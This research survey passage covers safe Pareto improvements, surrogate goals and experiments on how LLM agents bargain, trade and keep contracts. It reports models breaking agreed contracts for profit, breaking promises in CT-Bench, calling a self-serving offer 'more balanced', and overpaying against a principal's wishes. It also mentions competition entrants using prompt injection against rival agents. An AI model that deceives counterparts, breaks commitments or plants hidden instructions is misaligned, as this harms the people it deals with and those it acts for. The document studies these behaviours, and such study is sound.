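The delegates have to treat the stand-off as a war, or the terms would change. If they acted on its true value of 0.4, each would always demand the desert, because yielding to a demand brings only 0.2. Both countries would then get 0.4, and a country whose delegate would otherwise have won 0.8 would regret the reform. Each country also has to make its instruction conditional on the other's, as in program equilibrium, because a country that disarmed alone would risk being invaded.

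Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that the countries may fail to agree on how to split the desert because they disagree about what would happen without a deal. If each expects its own delegate to win, each expects 0.8, and no division of the desert can give both that much. Asking them for their expectations may not help, since each gains by claiming to expect victory. The new instructions are better for both countries whatever they believe, and don't require them to agree on what is fair.

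Sauerberg and Oesterheld also propose a way to recover the rest of the loss, if the countries can transfer utility as they would money. Before the delegates choose, the countries sell an outside investor a promise that, after a clash, they will split the desert peacefully and hand over all the proceeds. An investor who expects a clash 36 per cent of the time would pay up to 0.36. If the countries share that price equally, each expects 0.32 + 0.18 = 0.5, as much as from an even split. The delegates still get 0 from a clash, so their incentives stay the same. But the investor must not be able to influence the delegates, and the countries must not commit to a clash in advance to raise the price.

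In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), programs work out what they would have done by default and, if the result is inefficient, replace it with one that is better for both. All these methods require the programs or delegates to bargain as before, even though they know that failure will do less harm. Oesterheld and Conitzer express this requirement as an assumption that delegates play two games the same way if the games differ only in labels and units of utility. They also assume that delegates never choose an option if another is better whatever the other side does.

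### Threats against a substitute

One agent can sometimes make conflict less harmful without the other's help. Suppose Alice threatens to run negative advertisements about Bob's business unless Bob's AI agent gives up a local market. The advertisements would cost Alice $100 and Bob $1,000. The market is worth $300 to either of them, and Bob's agent gives in to such threats 60 per cent of the time.

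Bob could give his agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from anything he cares about. For instance, the agent could treat Alice burning $100 of her own money as just as bad as the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. She expects to gain 0.6 × $300 − 0.4 × $100 = $140 from either threat. Bob expects to lose $580 if she threatens the advertisements, but only $180 if she threatens to burn the money, because he loses nothing when his agent refuses and she burns it.

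Alice would have reason to resist Bob's use of an agent that never gave in to threats, because it would deprive her of her expected gain. A surrogate goal leaves her prospects unchanged. It also doesn't require Bob to judge how strong her bargaining position is, as he would have to if he offered her a payment to leave him alone.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can behave in this way. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. Each scenario has a version with an ordinary threat, one with a threat to burn money and one with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. They compared four methods:

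- A prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- Further training (fine-tuning) teaches the model to answer threats to burn money as it answers ordinary ones.
- A three-step procedure asks the model whether the text contains a threat to burn money, has it rewrite that threat as an ordinary one, and then asks for a response to the rewritten text. Each step takes place in a separate conversation.
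- The same three steps use a model with extra training in rewriting threats.

The three-step procedure hides the original threat from the model when it decides. If the model saw that threat, it might refuse more often because burning money won't hurt its user.

Some models tended never to give in to threats, which would have made the test trivial, while even strong models often gave in to pointless threats. To get a useful baseline, Oesterheld and colleagues wrote prompts that produced more varied responses to ordinary threats and discouraged giving in to pointless ones.

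The main measure compares how often a model gives in to the ordinary threat before the change and to the threat to burn money afterwards. It averages the squared differences, using 20 sampled responses per scenario. Fine-tuning came closest to a perfect match, the three-step procedure was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. This ranking held across the language models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, although only GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned. GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, so the three-step procedure produced usable results for it in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

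A surrogate goal could also make an agent waste effort on stopping money from burning when nobody has made a threat. Oesterheld and colleagues checked this with 1,216 other scenarios. Their rough estimates of the average change in the models' behaviour are:

| Method | Change when there is no threat |
|---|---|
| Three steps | At most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | Slightly over 5 points |
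| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | Over 10 points |

The simple prompt also lowered some scores on general tests. Claude 3 Opus did much worse, mostly because it refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores didn't fall. The other methods had little or no effect on these scores. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step procedure because it had the fewest side effects and was nearly as accurate as fine-tuning.

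These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so newer ones may follow a simple prompt more reliably. A harder problem is that the models could only give in or refuse. Bob might answer negative advertisements with a positive campaign, but it isn't clear what the matching response to burned money would be. The experiment also had no real opponent who could choose what to threaten.

### Will the other side accept the substitute?

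If Bob's agent responds to both threats in the same way, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless one, and she may go on threatening the advertisements. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less likely to give in to the threat against the advertisements. If the agent gave in to that threat 55 per cent of the time, Alice would expect only $120 from it, compared with $140 from threatening to burn money. But if she threatened the advertisements anyway, Bob's expected loss would rise from $580 to $615.

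Alice also has to believe that the agent treats the two threats alike. If she suspects that it will ignore a threat to burn money, she will threaten something that hurts Bob instead. The three-step procedure might be easier to check than fine-tuning, because Bob can show her the instructions for each step, but she still has to trust that he is running them. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that use only promises whose breach the other side can detect by observing how the game went. Because the other side detects a breach only after the damage is done, such promises suit agents that will deal with each other again or can sue.

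A different objection is that several safe improvements may be available, and the agents may disagree about which to use. In the desert example, the countries could arrange for an unarmed clash to be worth 0.6 to country 1 and 0.2 to country 2, or the reverse. Both countries would prefer either arrangement to war. But if each insists on the arrangement that favors it, the old instructions apply and the risk of war returns.

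Less is at stake in this second dispute. With a 36 per cent chance of a clash, the countries are arguing over how to share an expected saving of 0.288, while the desert itself is worth 1. If they fail to agree, they forgo only this saving.

How hard it is to agree on an improvement depends on the method. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 actions and examined how often the players preferred different improvements and how much each would gain from the other's favourite. Changing only what the delegates value tended to make bargaining easier than the other methods. Letting the players pay each other made improvements more common and larger but harder to agree on, because payments let one player take a larger share of the gains at the other's expense.

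## How AI language models bargain

In the surrogate-goal experiment, language models could only give in to a threat or refuse. In other experiments, mostly from 2026, they haggle over prices, trade goods and sign contracts. Each model usually has written instructions (a prompt) to earn as much as it can for itself. Some experiments test whether the models reach a deal, a few test whether they keep it, and others show only who gets more.

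### Haggling over one price

Two agents that haggle over a single price have opposite interests, except that both lose if the talks fail. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten recent models from OpenAI (GPT), Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude) and xAI (Grok), each against a copy of itself. One copy was a seller, and the other was a buyer who valued the item at more than the seller's cost. They took turns sending messages, up to a limit of two, four or six, and the last message could only accept or reject. This setting tests whether the agents reach a deal and who gets more from it.

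The agents' information also varied, from coarse, where each learned only that some price would benefit both, to full, where each knew the other's exact limit.

If two selfish agents know both limits, the one that starts should get nearly everything. The number of messages is even, so the starting agent also makes the last possible offer, and it loses nothing by waiting until then. The table gives the seller's average share of the surplus in completed deals.

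| Model and conditions | Seller starts | Buyer starts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, two messages, coarse information | 68.8% | 27.4% |
| GPT-5.1, two messages, full information | 97.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.1, six messages, full information | 74.5% | 32.6% |
| Grok 4.7, six messages, full information | 98.7% | 17.4% |

With two messages and full information, GPT-5.1 came very close to the selfish prediction. People are less extreme. In Chlaß and Miettinen's plain ultimatum game, responders got about 30 per cent of the money on average, even counting rejected offers.

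With more messages, most models moved towards an even split, although the starting agent had no selfish reason to concede. Erdogan and colleagues score each deal by 4s(1−s), where s is the seller's share. This is the product from Nash's rule, rescaled so that an even split scores 1 and a deal that gives one side everything scores 0. For Claude Opus 5.5, the average score of completed deals rose from 0.24 with two messages to 0.92 with six. If all deals with the same number of messages had the same split, these averages would mean splits of roughly 94–6 and 64–36.

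GPT-5.1 made more use of the last offer. With full information, 57 per cent of its six-message talks reached the fifth message, the last that could contain an offer. In about three quarters of these, the agent asked for more than it had asked for before. With coarse information, only 17 per cent of the talks reached the fifth message.

Full information could make deals both more likely and less even. For Grok 4.7 with six messages, it raised the agreement rate from 80 to 100 per cent, but the average score of completed deals fell from 0.89 to 0.17. Whether that is an improvement depends on the standard, since no surplus was wasted any more but one side got most of it. If failed talks count as 0, full information raised the average score for seven of the ten models at six messages.

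### Demands made at the same moment

When agents make their demands simultaneously, none can respond to the others'. Erdogan and colleagues tested this in an auction where three buyers and three sellers each named one price. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. Pairs traded in that order, each at the midpoint of its two prices, until a bid was below its paired asking price. The agents knew how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost in the coarse-information condition, and the exact values and costs in the full-information condition.

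The table gives the share of the possible gains that the agents realised.

| Model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 99% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 64% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97% | 62% |

The auction still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, but the sellers now asked for more than the buyers offered. Full information led sellers to raise their asking prices in all ten models and buyers to lower their bids in nine. Suppose a seller has a cost of 30 and a buyer has a value of 90. If each knows the other's limit and claims two thirds of the surplus of 60, the seller asks for 70, the buyer offers 50, and they don't trade. If each claims 40 per cent, the seller asks for 54, the buyer offers 66, and they trade at 60.

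Trades failed here because buyers and sellers knew each other's limits, whereas in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem good trades fail because the limits are hidden. The two results are compatible because a buyer and a seller who know each other's limits can settle on any price in between, as in Nash's demand game, but they cannot choose one together in the auction. Full information did the most damage in markets where even the least valuable worthwhile trade brought a large surplus. In those markets, it reduced the number of trades for nine of the ten models and left it unchanged for the other. Khanna and colleagues similarly found that more information could harm negotiations between people when a lot was at stake.

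A shared cue can let agents coordinate without talking. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, used a game called the Bargaining Table, in which two players have positions on a nine-by-nine board with valuable disks on it. Without talking, each player assigns every disk either to itself or to the other. If their choices match, the chosen player gets the disk's value. If they don't, both lose 20 per cent of it.

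Suppose a disk is worth 1, the other player gives it up with probability q, and each player loses 0.2 if both claim it or both give it up. Claiming the disk is then worth q − 0.2(1−q) on average, and giving it up is worth −0.2q, so claiming is better whenever q is above 1/7. If the players had no cue and randomised so that neither could gain by changing its odds, each would claim the disk six times out of seven. Their choices would clash 76 per cent of the time, and each player would lose about 0.03 on average. If both expect each disk to go to the nearer player, they avoid every clash.

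Aharon and colleagues paired two of OpenAI's openly available models, GPT-oss-20B and the larger GPT-oss-120B, with choices that researchers had recorded from university students in 2020. The experiment tests whether the players reach a compromise in a single round. These are the average payoffs under three kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | Smaller model (model, human) | Larger model (model, human) |
|---|---|---|
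| Plain | 28.5, 18.8 | 28.5, 32.0 |
| Cooperative | 29.9, 18.1 | 29.1, 32.9 |
| Greedy | 25.3, 15.0 | 27.3, 31.5 |

With the plain prompt, the larger model earned no more than the smaller one, but the human on the other side earned 70 per cent more than with the smaller model. The larger model's results were close to those of a simple strategy that gives each disk to the nearer player. Longer reasoning before answering didn't reliably improve either side's payoff. The greedy prompt lowered the payoffs of both models, though only slightly for the larger one. The students' choices were recordings, so the students couldn't give way to a greedy model or retaliate against it.

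### Trades that can help both sides

Agents' interests conflict less when they value goods differently. In a third test by Erdogan and colleagues, two agents held stocks of two resources, and each preferred the one the other had plenty of. They could send up to eight messages in total. With coarse information, each agent knew which resource the other preferred, and with full information it also knew by how much. Like the test of haggling over a price, this one shows whether the agents reach a good deal and who gets more.

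In one market, two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 that had coarse information exchanged two units of each resource, which was the best possible trade. When they had full information, one agent gave one unit and got two in return. That agent gained more, but the total gain fell to 75 per cent of the maximum.

That example isn't typical of Claude Sonnet 5, whose average total gain rose from 72 to 86 per cent of the maximum with full information. GPT-6 Sol's average fell from 98 to 91 per cent. It had already found nearly all the gains with coarse information, so exact values could add little except opportunities to claim a larger share. In markets that gave the second agent more room to do this, that agent's gain rose by 11 percentage points of the maximum, while the first agent's fell by 22.5 points.

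When there were ten resources instead of two, full information raised the total gains for nine of the ten models and made almost no difference for GPT-6 Sol. GPT-5.1's total gains rose from 64 to 80 per cent. There were so many possible trades that a ranking of preferences no longer led the agents to the best ones.

In another version, a mediator received the exact values and looked for the trade with the highest total gain that both agents would accept. The results were nearly optimal in the same markets where agents bargaining directly did better with coarse information. Exact values can therefore help agents find a good trade without helping one exploit the other, if the mediator keeps the values private.

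The agents could also mislead each other in conversation. A copy of GPT-5.1 called its counteroffer "more balanced" although the offer would have raised its share from 27 to 93 per cent. The other agent objected, and they reached a more even deal.

### Comparing ways to sustain cooperation

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. Without any help, every model except GPT-4o cheated almost always.

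The researchers then added one of four mechanisms:

- Repetition: the same agents meet again, with an 80 per cent chance of another round each time.
- Reputation: agents change partners every round but can see a new partner's record.
- Mediation: an agent can let a mediator choose for it, and everyone knows the mediator's plan in advance.
- Contracts: the agents agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

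For mediation and contracts, the models wrote proposals and voted on them.

In this study's prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. An agent that cheats alone gets 3, and the other gets 0. A contract can make cooperation the better choice whatever the other agent does, for example by requiring an agent that cheats alone to pay the other 1.5. Cheating a cooperative partner then yields 1.5, less than the 2 from cooperating, and cooperating with a cheater yields 1.5, more than the 1 from cheating back. A mediator that cooperates only if both agents have delegated to it works like the rigid program that keeps to the midpoint only with a copy of itself.

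Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation in equilibrium, but the mechanisms differed widely in practice. In the table, 0 means that everyone cheats and 1 means that everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more.

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
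| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Reputation worked poorly partly because the models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record yet. Mediation was less effective because GPT-4o and a small Qwen model often didn't delegate to the mediator. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the best choice but still chose at random in order to "stay unpredictable."

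The models cooperated most under contracts, but they split the gains unevenly. The Gemini version without reasoning earned an average of 1.14, more than it would have if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues think it was sometimes too generous.

Most of this evidence concerns whether agents start to cooperate. The repeated games also test whether they continue, but only for five rounds on average. The mediator and the contracts took effect automatically, so an agent that had accepted either couldn't break the deal.

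### Contracts between unequal agents

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, studied agents that can break a promise. In their game, CT-Bench, two copies of a model each try to cross a four-by-four board from one corner to the opposite one. Moving onto a square uses up a chip of the square's colour. One agent has mostly red chips and the other mostly blue ones. An agent that gets across scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left. Otherwise it scores nothing.

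The agents can promise to pay for each other's later moves, so the game tests whether they reach a deal and whether they keep it. Across six models, agents failed to keep an average of 32 per cent of these promises. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for the smaller of two Qwen models.

On half of the 80 boards, the red agent can reach the goal alone and the blue agent can't. Without a deal, red can get 70 points and blue gets nothing. If each pays for one of the other's moves, both can get 70, so red gains nothing. If blue pays for two moves and red for one, red can get 75 and blue 65. Without contracts, no model found a way for both sides to gain on any of these unequal boards.

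In the most successful kind of contract, the agents negotiated which squares each would pay for. Another model turned their agreement into code, which the game carried out. These contracts raised the weaker agent's average reward on the unequal boards by 68 per cent, with no significant change for the stronger one. Half of them gave both agents the same number of squares. A selfish red agent has no reason to accept such a deal, even though it looks fair, unless it also gains a better route.

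Contracts in ordinary language did worse than coded contracts or no contract at all. On boards where each agent needed two chips from the other, both reached the goal 61 per cent of the time without a contract, 79 per cent with a coded contract and 46 per cent with a contract in ordinary language. Both kinds of contract covered about 1.3 squares per agent, so the agents usually needed further trades. But they proposed only 1.4 further trades per game after a contract in ordinary language, compared with 3.0 after a coded one, often because they treated the contract as enough.

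A third kind of contract let the agents promise each other points for reaching the goal. On 39 per cent of the unequal boards, only one of the two agents stood to receive any points. The form of a contract can therefore affect how even the compromise is, as well as whether the agents keep to it.

### Breaking a contract for profit

In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) examined whether contracts last without automatic enforcement. A customer and a supplier negotiated a contract, then alternated payments and deliveries for 11 weeks. The models tested were Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol.

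The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15 per cent of the contracts weren't expected to benefit both sides. In one setting with very unpredictable prices and deliveries, only three of the nine pairings of models reached contracts that benefited both sides on average. A simple program that started with high demands and gradually lowered them could find such contracts even in that setting.

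Sajja and colleagues tested whether the models would honour ready-made contracts with a partner that complied for as long as they did. The models broke between 16 and 90 per cent of the contracts, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol broke contracts most often as a customer, typically by withholding the last payment after receiving all the goods. It earned about 6 per cent more than a customer programmed to comply.

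A selfish customer has every reason to break the deal once the supplier has nothing left to withhold. If suppliers expected this, the deal could unravel, like any compromise with a known last period. The partner in this test stopped cooperating only after it had seen a breach, not in anticipation of one.

Suppliers broke between 16 and 42 per cent of the contracts. In one case, Claude Opus 5 delivered as agreed until the remaining payments no longer covered its costs, then deliberately stopped. The models broke easy contracts about as often as difficult ones.

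The researchers then told the models either not to break a contract first or that they would deal with the other side again. Breach rates fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent. The models also earned less, particularly as suppliers, so a principal interested only in profit might leave these instructions out.

### Does hard bargaining pay?

The answer matters to companies that already use such agents. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use them to negotiate deals with suppliers (MIT Sloan, 2026).

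Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues at MIT ran a competition in which people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. According to MIT Sloan, the agents held more than 180,000 negotiations with each other. The business school Católica Lisbon describes three role-plays, one in which any gain for one side was a loss for the other and two in which both could gain. The competition measured how much value the agents created together and how much each captured, but not whether deals lasted.

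*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports that warmth, dominance and planning all mattered. Warm agents tended to do better on all the main measures, while dominant agents were especially good at claiming value for themselves. Some entrants used prompt injection, hiding instructions in a message so that the other model would follow them. The results don't prove that warmth caused the success, because people who wrote warm prompts may also have written them more carefully.

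Other experiments suggest that tough bargaining works in some situations and backfires in others. In the point contracts that Wyse and colleagues studied, the stronger agent on unequal boards gained a net 7.4 points on average when it made take-it-or-leave-it demands. In the disk game, a greedy prompt lowered the model's own payoff. These findings fit the theory of commitment. The stronger agent on a CT-Bench board could reach the goal alone, and the weaker one could hear its demand and give way. In the disk game, the human had chosen without knowing what the model would claim, so a greedy claim could only take disks that the human had already given up.

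Capability matters as well as style. In Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, the researcher Jiaxin Pei warns that stronger agents can exploit weaker ones. Buyers with weaker agents tended to pay about 2 per cent more than they would have with equally capable ones. This price difference shows who gets more, but not whether the agents can compromise. An agent can also fail its principal without being outplayed. One buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone, and the buyer's agent agreed to pay $900.

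### Conditions outside the tests

When AI agents have bargained over real goods, the stakes have been small. In December 2025, Anthropic had Claude agents bargain for about seventy of its employees in a week-long experiment called Project Deal. Erdogan and colleagues report that the agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total, or a little over $21 each, and that the employees then exchanged the goods. Strangers may have less reason to honour such small deals than coworkers who see each other at work.

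In most of the other tests, the payoffs were only points. A prompt that tells a model to maximise its points doesn't give it a lasting interest in them, and adding a few sentences greatly reduced breaches of contract. The games also generally treated each extra point as equally valuable, so they provide little evidence about agents with diminishing returns or about all-or-nothing agents.

Many agents faced copies of themselves, which may make agreement easier. Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family coordinated better without communication than a mixed group did. But when Erdogan and colleagues paired four different models with one another, full information still lowered the gains from the auction in all six combinations.

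The experiments were also short, lasting six or eight messages, five rounds or 11 weeks. In the 11-week game, the agents couldn't renegotiate or even talk after signing. None of these experiments tests whether a compromise survives a lasting shift in power, or whether two agents would jointly cancel a punishment.

Few of the agents could bind themselves. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues separate binding offers from ordinary talk in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. An agent that makes a binding offer can't withdraw it after the other accepts, but it can still accept less later. The contracts in CoopEval and CT-Bench needed both sides' consent. The closest thing to a one-sided commitment was the last offer in the haggling test, which the rules made final. With two messages and full information, GPT-5.1 used it to take almost the whole surplus.
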